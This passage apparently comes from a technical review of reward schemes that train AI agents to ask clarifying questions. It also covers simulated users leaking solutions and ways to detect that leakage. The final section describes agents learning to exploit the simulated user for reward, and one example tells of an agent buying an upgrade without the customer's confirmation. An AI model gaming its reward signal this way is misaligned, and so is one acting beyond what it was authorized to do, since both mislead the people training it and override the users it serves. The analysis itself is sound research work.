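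GPT-5 had no such training, and its low effort score is hard to interpret. It could mean that GPT-5 asks burdensome questions or that it fails without asking, and these faults call for opposite remedies. The comparison shows that a 36B model can learn habits that a stronger model lacks by default, but not that training GPT-5 to do the same would be hard. The habits weren't specific to GPT-5-Nano, since the 36B model's effort score stayed between 75 and 89 when four other models played the user.

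The same introduction gives the average improvement as 16.72 points "over strong baselines including GPT-5". That figure is the improvement over the untrained Seed model, which had a higher average than GPT-5.

### Other ways to set the price

In 2026 work, Trinh and colleagues give a 0.3 bonus for a question that addresses a real gap and a 0.1 penalty for one that doesn't. Asking therefore raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a real gap is above 25%, even if the answer doesn't improve the result. PPP would give the agent almost nothing for the same question unless the answer led to a better result.

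Rewarding questions directly makes it easier for an agent to start asking, but it only makes sense if good questions lead to good code, as they do in Trinh and colleagues' tasks. Their rewards and penalties also discourage asking about everything. In one of their examples, an agent needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps. Under this scheme, it would gain 1.2 for the four good questions and lose 4.6 for the other 46. Training improved both the questions and the pass rate of a 32B model, and the gains carried over between database and software tasks.

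A reward can also penalize a model for not asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which isn't specific to code, subtracts 2.0 if the model gives a final answer too early and 0.8 if it asks a question that targets none of the missing points. A question that targets at least one of them earns 0.8, and one that covers them all earns 1.0. Guessing therefore gets the largest penalty at that stage, whereas in PPP an agent that guesses wrongly loses only the task reward. A heavy penalty for guessing suits giving medical advice better than writing a function that the user can test in a minute.

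In robot navigation, *Ask When It Pays* (2026) uses an evaluation score that resembles PPP's clipped reward. A robot that fails to reach its goal scores 0 regardless of how many questions it asked. If it succeeds, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_t w_t n_t\right)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of questions of type $t$ and $w_t$ their weight. Each question removes a fixed share of the score instead of a fixed amount, so a robot never reaches a point where further questions are free, as an agent can in PPP. But like PPP's clipping, the formula charges nothing for the questions in a failed attempt, which are the ones a user has most reason to resent.

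Vijayvargiya and colleagues reward their clarification model, CLARITI, for asking about information that affects the outcome and that users can realistically provide. They don't apply a penalty per question.

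## Training on the quality of the question: CLARITI and information gain

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), like Sun and colleagues with PPP, found that running complete bug fixes during training took too much computation. Their model, CLARITI, writes clarifying questions and leaves the code to a separate agent. To score a list of questions by its results, they would have had to get the answers, run the coding agent for up to 30 steps and run the project's tests. With 1,000 training tasks and eight lists of questions for each, a single pass would have taken 8,000 agent runs. Even then, they couldn't have told from a failed run whether the questions or the code were at fault.

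CLARITI scores the questions themselves instead of the finished work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, also does this, scoring each question by how much the user's answer reveals about the goal. Both rewards take much less compute than running the agent, but they are only useful if questions with high scores lead to better results.

### Six kinds of missing information

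CLARITI, from April 2026, asks all its questions in one message before the coding agent starts. To decide which questions deserve the most reward, Vijayvargiya and colleagues first studied what real bug reports leave out. Human experts had rated 112 SWE-bench issues as badly underspecified, and the researchers sorted the experts' explanations into six kinds of missing information. They found no new kinds when they checked another 50 issues.

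They then estimated how much each kind of information matters. GPT-5 wrote three vague versions of each SWE-bench Verified issue, each leaving out different kinds of information, and an agent based on Seed-OSS-36B attempted 700 of the 1,500 versions. They trained simple statistical models to predict the agent's success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values to divide each prediction among those kinds.

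Shapley values come from game theory. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of success without error information or a description of the expected behavior, 35% with error information alone, 25% with expected behavior alone, and 44% with both. Error information adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17 points. Expected behavior adds 5 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point increase.

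CLARITI's reward weights each kind of information based on the average size of its Shapley values. The paper reports two sets of weights.

| Missing information | Example | Share of the 112 issues | Weight (main text) | Weight (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | A stack trace | 65% | 0.340 | 1.00 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 37% | 0.184 | 0.60 |
| Version or environment | The Python version | 3% | 0.163 | 0.59 |
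| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 | 0.42 |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 33% | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 15% | 0.065 | 0.23 |

The two sets of weights use different scales. They also differ on expected behavior, which gets less than a third of the weight of error information in one set and more than half in the other. The main text's weights fit the paper's reported Shapley values. However, CLARITI's published relevance score of 0.622 is close to the 0.625 that the appendix's weights give for its mix of questions, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues probably used the appendix's weights, at least for evaluation.

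The estimates behind the weights are uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend, not an established ranking. They report that their statistical models were over 80% accurate in predicting whether the agent would succeed, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76.3% of the 700 issues, so always predicting failure should have been right that often. If so, knowing which kinds of information were present improved the predictions only a little.

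The paper is also inconsistent about what people leave out. In its table, error information is missing from 65% of the issues and expected behavior from 33%, as above, but in its text the figures are reversed. This matters because Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people omit most often is not the information agents need most, and that the reward has to correct for this. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most valuable, so the reward has much less to correct.

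### Four reward stages

CLARITI is a version of Qwen3-8B, first trained on 3,000 examples of vague issues paired with suitable questions. After this supervised training, it often asked about details already in the issue and reused the same generic questions. Reinforcement learning with GRPO was meant to correct both problems. The judge, a larger model called Qwen3-32B, scores each list of questions in four stages.

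| Stage | Score | Failure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Not redundant | 1 minus the share of questions that the vague issue already answers | Asking for a build's exit code when the issue states it |
| Diverse | 1 minus the share of questions that resemble others in this list or in recent ones | Using one template, such as a request for version numbers, for every issue |
| Answerable | Share of questions that the full issue answers | Asking about internals that users can't see, such as the order in which middleware runs |
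| Relevant | Average weight of the kinds of information requested | Asking mostly about less useful information, such as external references |

The reward is the average of the four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

A list that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages gets zero in all the later ones. The order matters because the full issue also answers every redundant question, so without the first stage the model could get a perfect answerability score by asking only about what it had just read. Requests for version numbers are often answerable too, so the diversity stage has to stop the model from asking for them on every issue.

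No simulated user answers CLARITI's questions during training, so CLARITI can't pick up a simulated user's habits, although it could learn to ask questions that suit the judge. To score answerability, the judge reads the full issue and tries to answer each question from it. A question counts as unanswerable if the judge can't answer it or if it is as generic as "Any other details?" GPT-5 simulates a user only in the evaluation, where the coding agent receives its answers.

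The duplicate-records example shows what this reward encourages. The table uses the appendix's weights and treats all three questions as being about expected behavior.

| List of questions | Not redundant | Diverse | Answerable | Relevant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a duplicate? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus: which record should it keep? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
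| Both, plus: should it remove duplicates or flag them? | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The function needs both missing details, but asking for both earns no more than asking for one, because every score is a proportion or an average. An extra question raises the reward only if it is better than the rest of the list, and a doubtful one lowers it. The reward therefore favors short lists, even though it has no penalty for each question.

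Over 200 training steps, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. The model first learned to avoid redundant questions, then to ask more varied ones. Answerability improved more slowly, probably because the model has to predict what a report would contain without seeing it.

### Results on 250 issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the questions on 250 vague SWE-bench Verified issues, with the same Seed-OSS-36B agent writing the code each time.

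| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
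| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

The agent solved 92 issues with CLARITI's questions instead of 56, a difference too large to be chance. It solved 89 with GPT-5's questions. The three-issue lead could easily be luck, so the more important result is that CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. But GPT-5's instructions only specified "a limited number" of questions, and it might have done just as well with a limit of three questions.

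Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI reaches 88% of the result the agent gets when it has the full issue. The agent already reaches 54% without asking any questions, so a more informative measure is that CLARITI closed about three quarters of the gap between asking no questions and having the full issue.

The paper also says that CLARITI needs about half as many interactions with the user. Every model sent a single message in this experiment, but CLARITI's messages were easier to answer. For a bug that put stray spaces into PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. One of GPT-5 Nano's questions asked for the entire build process, including the commands, the Makefile and any custom scripts. 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

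The training tasks came from different projects than the test issues, but the six weights came from vague versions of issues in SWE-bench Verified, which also supplied the test issues. Six numbers can't hold much information about particular bugs, so this overlap probably gave CLARITI only a slight advantage.

### Good scores without good results

The supervised model's questions were more often answerable than CLARITI's, yet the agent solved only 24.2% of the issues with them. (That figure is odd, since 24.2% of 250 issues is 60.5.) CLARITI asked more questions, which explains part of the difference. Multiplying the number of questions per issue by the share that were answerable gives about 0.6 useful answers per issue for the supervised model and 1.1 for CLARITI.

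This doesn't explain the results of the two versions with a stage removed. Both got about 0.85 useful answers per issue, but the agent solved 61 issues with the version trained without the answerability stage and 80 with the other. The version trained without that stage even scored higher on relevance.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. GPT-5 Nano's results don't fit this explanation well. It asked about twice as many unanswerable questions as the version without the answerability stage, and the agent solved 74 issues with its help. Either the scores don't capture something important about a list of questions, or results vary a lot between training runs. Repeating each training run a few times would help show which.

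### Scoring the answer by what it reveals

CLARITI's reward estimates whether a question could be answered, while the information-gain reward requires an actual answer and measures how much easier the answer makes it to predict the user's goal.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer-service tasks. After each of the agent's tool calls, such as looking up an order, this clarifier either asks the user a question or lets the agent continue. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G^*$ a written description of the user's true goal, $L$ tokens long. The reward is

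$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x)$$

The training program feeds the model the true description of the goal one token at a time and records the probability the model gives to each token, first without the question and answer and then with them. The model doesn't have to write out the goal itself. If the clarifier asks nothing, the two terms are the same and the reward is zero.

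Bayes' rule shows what kind of answer earns a high reward:

$$\frac{P(G^* \mid x, Q, A)}{P(G^* \mid x, Q)} = \frac{P(A \mid x, Q, G^*)}{P(A \mid x, Q)}$$

Asking a question doesn't change what the user wants, so the denominator on the left is simply $P(G^* \mid x)$. The logarithm of the left side is then $L$ times the reward, which gives

$$L \cdot R = \log P(A \mid x, Q, G^*) - \log P(A \mid x, Q)$$

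An answer therefore earns a reward if a user with this particular goal is more likely to give it than users in general. "Yes, please" earns little because people with many different goals would say it. This is what the reward is meant to measure, but its exact value may differ because language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately.

Suppose the goal is the four tokens "match emails, keep newest", and the clarifier has seen only "remove duplicate records". The probabilities in this example are invented.

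| Exchange | match | emails | keep | newest | Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.04 | 0 |
| "When do two records count as duplicates?" "When their emails match." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.72 | 0.32 |
| "Should I remove them or flag them?" "Remove them." | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 | −1.07 | −0.03 |
| "Any other details?" The user recites the whole goal. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.93 |

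The redundant question earns slightly less than silence because it distracts the model. The generic question earns almost three times as much as the good one because information gain depends on how much the simulated user reveals, whether or not the agent asked for it. The researchers therefore trained with a strict simulator, which they told to reveal details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

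*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* includes a real case in which a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Before the agent asked anything, the average log-probability of the goal was −3.26. Asking the customer to confirm the new pair lowered it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When the agent asked how they wanted to pay, the customer gave a gift card number, which raised the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

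The paper attributes the drop after the first question to a length penalty, but the formula has no such penalty, because $L$ is the length of the goal, which stays the same. The drop must come from the model's own predictions. The second question was only about payment, but the customer's reply also repeated the color, material and size of both pairs of shoes. Those words are part of the goal too, so some of the reward may have come from details that nobody had asked for.

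### Results on customer-service tasks

The researchers tested the clarifier on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. None of the tasks involved writing code. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and the averages below give the two domains equal weight.

| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
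| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the probability after the answer only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

Of the three training rewards, only information gain did better than asking no questions. It also cut questions by more than two thirds compared with the untrained model. Subtracting the earlier probability evidently matters, since without that step a question can score well just because the goal was already easy to predict.

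The gain from 15.4% to 17.8% amounts to about two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks. The agent failed more than 80% of the tasks even when the user stated everything at the start, so there was little more to gain. On the airline tasks, the agent scored 17.3% when it asked questions and 16% when it had full information. That difference is less than one task, so it doesn't need the explanation the researchers suggest, which is that details are easier to use when they arrive a few at a time.

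The judge's poor result doesn't necessarily count against CLARITI's approach, because the two judges had different tasks. CLARITI's judge reads the full issue and checks one property at a time. The judge in this comparison ranked questions by overall quality, and its printed instructions include the conversation but not the user's goal, so it had no reliable way to tell which missing detail mattered.

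Results with other agents are more encouraging. Without further training, the same clarifier improved the success rates of all five agents, raising the average from 23.6% to a reported 27.3%. (The five published rates average 27.0%, so the gain is about 3.4 percentage points instead of 3.7.) DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 33.3% to 39.7% with the trained clarifier, but it reached 39.6% with an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier. The main benefit of training in that case was fewer questions, 0.7 per task instead of 2.7.

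### Who measures the gain

In the June method, the model that asks the questions also measures the information gain. Training the model therefore changes the measurement too, so the same question and answer may earn a different reward later.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested whether this matters, using questions about financial tables. In its main method, a frozen copy of the model measures the gain. When the model in training measured it instead, answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The effect is large, but it comes from one training run of each kind. In the June experiments, training stayed stable without a frozen copy, so the problem may depend on the task or on the rest of the reward.

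When Li and colleagues calculate the earlier probability, they also keep the agent's question and remove only the user's reply, whereas the June formula removes both. A clarifier trained with the June formula could earn a reward by putting a correct guess into its question, even if the reply added nothing.

Information gain can't reward a question the model never asks. Li and colleagues therefore add 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtract 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. Without this term, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. But the term requires someone to label every training request as clear or ambiguous.

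### What both rewards miss

CLARITI's weights are averages over many issues, so a request for a stack trace gets the highest weight even when the agent could run the program and get the trace itself in a few seconds. On another issue, the expected return value may be the only thing that matters, but asking for it still gets a lower weight. The reward also doesn't measure whether the coding agent will make good use of an answer. But an overly helpful user can't inflate the reward, because training involves no user.

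Information gain depends on how hard the words of the goal are to predict, which can have little to do with their importance. Suppose a 50-token specification says to keep the newest record and to log a particular ten-token message. Learning that the word is "newest" and not "oldest" might raise the probability of one token from 0.5 to 1, for a reward of 0.014. Learning the exact message might raise the probability of each of its ten tokens from 0.1 to 1, for a reward of 0.46. The question about the message would then earn about 33 times as much reward as the question about the record, even if the hidden tests check only which record remains.

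An informative answer can also come too late. In one airline task, the customer wanted an upgrade for up to $600, and it wasn't clear whether this limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked, and the customer explained, but the agent had already bought the upgrade without the customer's confirmation.

There is some evidence from code on how far information gain can replace tests. Kong and colleagues use a related reward, which measures how much a reply changes the agent's next step and so doesn't require the hidden goal. On ColBench, Qwen3-4B solved 15.3% of tasks before training and 28.5% after training on this reward alone. The best existing method that they compared reached 36.1%, and combining their reward with the test results reached 43.9%. Information gain was therefore a useful addition to the tests but a poor substitute for them. (With Qwen2.5-7B, information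 gain alone supposedly solved 34.2% of tasks while passing only 28.5% of the tests. This is impossible, because a solved task is one in which every test passes.)

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of information that doesn't help. An agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive can settle the choice.

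Like Khebour and Krishnaswamy, Huang and colleagues measure a question's value by running the agent from the same point with and without the question and comparing the average results. If the agent ignores the answer, or would have asked the same question anyway, the value is close to zero. With Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings they tested, which included travel planning and customer service but not programming. Comparing two questions takes at least four complete runs. For an agent that fixes bugs in real projects, this would bring back the heavy computation that CLARITI's reward was designed to avoid.

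## Leakage of the solution through the simulated user

A simulated user can answer questions because it has information that the agent lacks. Leakage happens when the user reveals the solution, or details that the agent didn't ask for. This is a problem in training because the reward rises whether the agent asked a good question or the user revealed too much.

Comparing the simulated user's answer with the agent's question reveals leaks. The user should give any detail the agent asked for, but anything else from the hidden specification is a leak. Any part of the solution, such as code, a description of the algorithm or a hidden test, is a leak even if the agent asked for it, because an agent that asks "What code should I write?" and gets an answer learns nothing about which details matter.

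### Four answers to one question

Suppose the request is "remove duplicate records", and the agent asks when two records count as duplicates.

| The simulated user's answer | What it reveals | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "When their emails match, ignoring case." | What the agent asked for | Find out which record to keep, then write the function |
| "When their emails match, ignoring case. Keep the newest." | The second requirement as well | Write the function |
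| "Convert each email to lower case, store the latest record for each one, and return the stored records." | The algorithm | Translate the answer into Python |
| "If I pass in Ana@example.com and ana@example.com, I should get one record back." | A hidden test | Work out the general rule, or just make this case pass |

Many people would give the second answer, and it would help an agent in real use. In training, however, it makes the second question seem useless. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, a passing attempt receives 0.9 if the agent stops after this answer and 0.8 if it also asks which record to keep. Training then reinforces stopping after one question, so the agent would have to guess which record to keep when a user answers only what it asks.

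The fourth answer is a leak only because the code is later scored on the same example. People often explain what they want with examples, and an answer that used a different pair of emails would have been fine.

### What each simulated user can give away

The simulated user can't leak what it has never seen, so its access to information limits the damage.

| Setup | What the simulated user has | What it could leak |
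|---|---|---|
| ColBench | The reference code | Every condition, constant and field name, and the algorithm |
| *Ambig-SWE* | The full issue, the developers' discussion and the files to change | The cause of the bug, any fix proposed in the text, and where to make it |
| PPP | The precise bug report | Any fix proposed in the report |
| ClarifyGPT | The test cases | Inputs with their expected outputs |
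| CLARITI's evaluation | The full issue | Any fix proposed in the issue |

ColBench's rule against writing code stops the simulated user from copying out the solution, but would still allow the description of the algorithm in the first table.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tell the simulated user to provide information from the issue when a question directly relates to it, to stay in character as the person who reported the bug, to be concise, and to stop after three turns. If a question is unrelated or the user is unsure, it should say that it doesn't have the information. No rule forbids revealing code or a fix, and only the request for concise replies discourages extra details.

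Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that the simulated user keeps to what the original reporter knew, but its instructions also contain the developers' discussion and the list of files, which the reporter may never have seen. They explain that a user might know more than the first message contains, and that they wanted to study how agents use information, not to imitate real users. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but reusing these instructions for training would reward agents for getting information that many real users can't provide.

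In ClarifyGPT, Mu and colleagues give the simulated user instructions with worked examples, each containing a request, its tests, some questions and their answers. These examples probably influence whether the simulated user states a general rule or repeats an expected output from the tests.

In PPP, Sun and colleagues count an answer as low-effort even if it recites the whole bug report, so their effort penalties do not discourage such leaks.

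*User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* notes that such benchmarks typically simulate the user by prompting another language model with a goal and a description of how to behave. A rule against leaking the solution is then only an instruction that the model might not follow, so the replies have to be checked.

### What the user revealed in *Ambig-SWE*

In some of the conversations that Vijayvargiya and colleagues print, the simulated user does not leak the solution. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 asked which class or method failed on byte input, the user named the method and added nothing.

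Other cases are harder to classify. One issue concerns `InheritDocstrings`, which copies documentation from a parent class. When DeepSeek-V2 asked about its purpose and current implementation, the user replied that it uses `inspect.isfunction`, which fails for properties. This answers the question but also identifies the faulty check, which is much of the work of fixing a bug. Qwen 3 Coder asked which classes or modules showed the problem and received the path of the file that contains `InheritDocstrings`.

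File paths are the only kind of sensitive information that the paper tracks across all the issues. The user's list contains the files that need changing, so each path reveals a small part of the solution.

| Agent | Issues where it got a path | Solved without a path | Solved with a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
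| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The agents chose when to ask for a path, so these comparisons don't establish that the paths caused the differences. If they did, the paths added about 3 percentage points to Haiku's overall success rate and 2.6 to DeepSeek-V2's. DeepSeek-V2 solved about 7% of the issues, so the paths would account for more than a third of its successes. On issues where it didn't get a path, it did worse than when it couldn't ask questions at all, so its benefit from asking came entirely from the issues where the user gave it a path. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less from paths, probably because it can find the files itself.

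It is less clear whether the user revealed too much in reply to generic questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that Llama's questions were too general and obtained little information. They measured how far the answers moved a numerical representation of the agent's knowledge, and Llama scored 0.101 against 0.179 for Qwen 3 Coder. But Llama asked 2.6 questions per issue and Qwen asked 6.0, so Llama got slightly more per question. Later answers tend to repeat earlier ones, which lowers Qwen's average. In one printed example, Llama asked about known workarounds and the user said it didn't have that information, so at least in that case, the user didn't recite the issue in reply to a generic question.

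Scores of this kind can also hide leakage because they count all new information, including details the agent didn't ask for. The paper's second measure, a GPT-4o judge, gives higher marks to answers with specific new details, such as file names. If the simulated user had quoted the fix, the agent's questions would probably have scored higher on both measures.

### Leaks outside the answers

A bug report can contain its own fix. In their work on CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues reproduce an issue titled "Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin". The title states the change, and the text points to the code responsible. A simulated user given this report has the solution even if it isn't given the developers' final code.

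The six kinds of missing information in CLARITI's reward include "implementation details", which covers proposed solutions and the exact functions to change. This kind has the second-highest weight, so a question about how to implement the fix can earn a high reward for drawing out the fix itself. Most people who use a coding agent haven't already worked out a solution, though a real reporter who had would happily share it.

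Vague prompts can also leak the solution. In *Ambig-SWE*, the vague version of the `InheritDocstrings` issue includes the cause of the bug, which is that the code relies on function checks that miss properties, so the agent knows the cause before it asks anything. On average, the vague versions contain 18% of the words in the full issues and 8.5% of the named entities. The median for entities is only 3%, so a minority of the vague versions keep many more. Even a prompt with low overlap can leak the answer. If the word "newest" remains in a request to remove duplicate records, the agent no longer needs to ask which record to keep.

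GPT-5 had access to the developers' fix and the tests when it wrote the vague issues for CLARITI's experiments. This may have helped it recognize which details would reveal the solution, but it also meant that details from the fix could end up in the vague issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked by hand whether 50 rewrites had removed the right information, kept the rest and read like plausible reports. Those checks could miss a detail added from the fix if the rewrite was supposed to keep its implementation details.

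The solution can also leak through the questions used for training. To create CLARITI's first training examples, DeepSeek-V3 removed information from an issue, listed what was missing and turned each gap into a question. It had seen the full issue, so it could have written "Should the comparison use `normalize_email`?" about a vague issue that never mentions that function. A model that imitates such questions learns to name details it has no access to, and on a new issue it would have to invent them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore removed questions that named something found only in the full issue. This filter wouldn't catch "Should I keep the newest record?", which suggests the right answer in ordinary words.

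### Did ClarifyGPT's tests leak?

Part of ClarifyGPT's improvement could have come from examples in the tests that its simulated user saw. The study with ten people can't rule this out, because Mu and colleagues also showed them the tests. GPT-4 passed 80.80% of the MBPP-sanitized problems with the people's answers and 78.69% with the simulated ones. The similar results suggest that the simulated user was a good substitute for people who could see the tests, but most users have no tests.

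The extended version of the benchmark is a better check because it has the same problems but about 100 tests for each instead of three. Code that handled only a few leaked examples would pass the original tests but fail many of those in the extended version.

| Source of the answers | Gain on the original tests | Gain on the extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 9.8 points | 8.7 points |
| Simulated user | 7.7 points | 7.0 points |

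Most of the gain remained on the extended benchmark, so the programs weren't just reproducing a few expected outputs. This check is more reliable for the people, who answered questions only about the original benchmark, than for the simulated user, which may have been given the extended tests when answering questions for the extended benchmark. In both cases, the tests could still have revealed general requirements that a typical user would have forgotten to mention.

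### How to test for leakage

A simple test for leakage is to replace the agent's questions with one fixed generic question, such as "Any other details?", and compare the pass rate with those of runs without questions and runs with the full specification. Suppose an agent passes 20% of its tasks without questions, 70% with its own questions and 80% with the full specification. If the generic question raises the pass rate to 25%, the agent's choice of questions matters a lot. If it raises the pass rate to 65%, most of the improvement that seemed to come from the agent's questioning skill comes from the simulated user.

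CLARITI's evaluation already covers no questions, CLARITI's own questions and the full issue, so one more run with a generic question would complete the comparison. The full-issue result also helps detect leakage. If an agent does clearly better by asking questions than by reading the full issue, the simulated user is probably revealing something that isn't in the issue. CLARITI does worse with its questions than with the full issue. But this check can't detect a fix that is in the issue itself, because that raises the full-issue result as well.

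Another test compares the answers with the reference code. Let $N(x)$ be the set of function names, field names and constants in a text $x$, and let $p$ be everything the agent had before the answers, plus its own questions. The share of the code's new names that the answers reveal is

$$\frac{|(N(\text{answers}) \setminus N(p)) \cap N(\text{code})|}{|N(\text{code}) \setminus N(p)|}$$

This takes little enough compute to calculate for every conversation in training, and a sudden rise would be a reason to read some of them. A rise doesn't prove leakage, because a good answer about field names also raises the number. The formula also misses paraphrases, such as when the code calls `lower` and the user talks about "small letters". A language model could catch such cases by listing the facts in each answer and marking those that the question didn't ask for.

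The most direct test changes the hidden specification. Make a second version of the duplicate-records task in which the function has to keep the oldest record, and change the reference code and tests to match. Then look only at attempts in which the agent never asked which record to keep. Its choice shouldn't depend on which version it got, so any difference measures leakage:

$$\Delta = P(\text{keeps oldest} \mid \text{oldest required}) - P(\text{keeps oldest} \mid \text{newest required})$$

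As a hypothetical example, if the agent keeps the oldest record in 10% of these attempts under both versions, $\Delta$ is zero. If it does so in 60% of attempts when the specification requires the oldest and 10% otherwise, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and the agent must be getting information about the requirement. Repeating the comparison without a simulated user shows how much of that information comes from the vague prompt.

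Changing the specification also distinguishes leakage from memory. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder solved an issue about two-digit years without asking anything because it correctly assumed that the cutoff year was wrong, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to knowledge from its training. An agent that remembers the original answer will keep giving it after the specification changes, whereas an agent that benefits from a leak will follow the new version. Changing "newest" to "oldest" in a short function takes minutes, but changing a real bug requires a new report, a new fix and new tests that are consistent with the rest of the project.

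### What the defenses cost

Each defense against leakage makes the simulated user a little less helpful, and some make it more likely to give wrong answers. A user that never said anything couldn't leak the solution, but the model couldn't learn to ask useful questions from it.

Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time when it guesses and 80% of the time when the user answers its question correctly. If the user refuses to answer, the agent guesses. If the user gives a wrong answer, the agent believes it and always fails. The table shows how much asking raises the agent's chance of success.

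| Share of bad replies | Gain if the user refuses | Gain if the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0 |

A strict simulated user makes questions less valuable, so an agent trained with it will ask fewer of them at any given penalty per question. Wrong answers do more damage than refusals, so a user with strict rules should always be able to decline truthfully.

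**Restricted instructions**, like those of the strict simulator in the information-gain experiments, are the easiest defense to add. But the simulated user may withhold information it should give, as ColBench's user did with the ancestry ratio in the task about recognizing tribes.

**Scripted answers** let people check for leaks before training starts, because every possible reply already exists. For *ClarEval*, three senior engineers checked, among other things, whether the scripts matched the intended requirements. The scripts may include partial answers, so an agent can't always get everything from one question. But scripts can't handle unforeseen questions, and an entry that combines two requirements will leak one of them every time it is used.

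**A filter on answers** uses a second model to compare each draft reply with the question and delete whatever the agent didn't ask for. The agent and the simulated user can word their messages freely, but every answer needs an extra model call, and the filter can delete something the agent needed. It may be safer to select the information before the user replies. A model decides which items in the specification the question is about, and the simulated user sees only those. Trinh and colleagues do something similar when they match each question to a register and return the stored answer. If the match is wrong, the agent gets an irrelevant answer or none, but the rest of the specification stays hidden.

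**Withholding the code and tests** from the simulated user removes the worst leaks. For bug reports, this also means removing proposed fixes, the developers' discussion and the list of changed files from the user's copy. ColBench would need more preparation because its reference code is the only complete description of each task. Someone, or more likely a language model, would have to describe what each function should do without saying how. The training set would need 10,000 of these descriptions, but each would need checking only once, whereas a filter has to check every reply in every attempt.

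A simulated user without the code will sometimes be unable to answer a reasonable question about an edge case. If its instructions don't allow it to say so, it may make up an answer that conflicts with the hidden tests. The description has to cover everything the tests check, and comparing the two before training would catch many of the gaps.

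## How agents learn to exploit the simulated user

A simulated user can leak details to any agent, even an untrained one. Exploitation develops during training, as the agent learns to send the messages that get the most helpful replies. The reward doesn't depend on whether a real person would have replied the same way, so training reinforces any phrasing that works on the simulator, even if it wouldn't work on a person.

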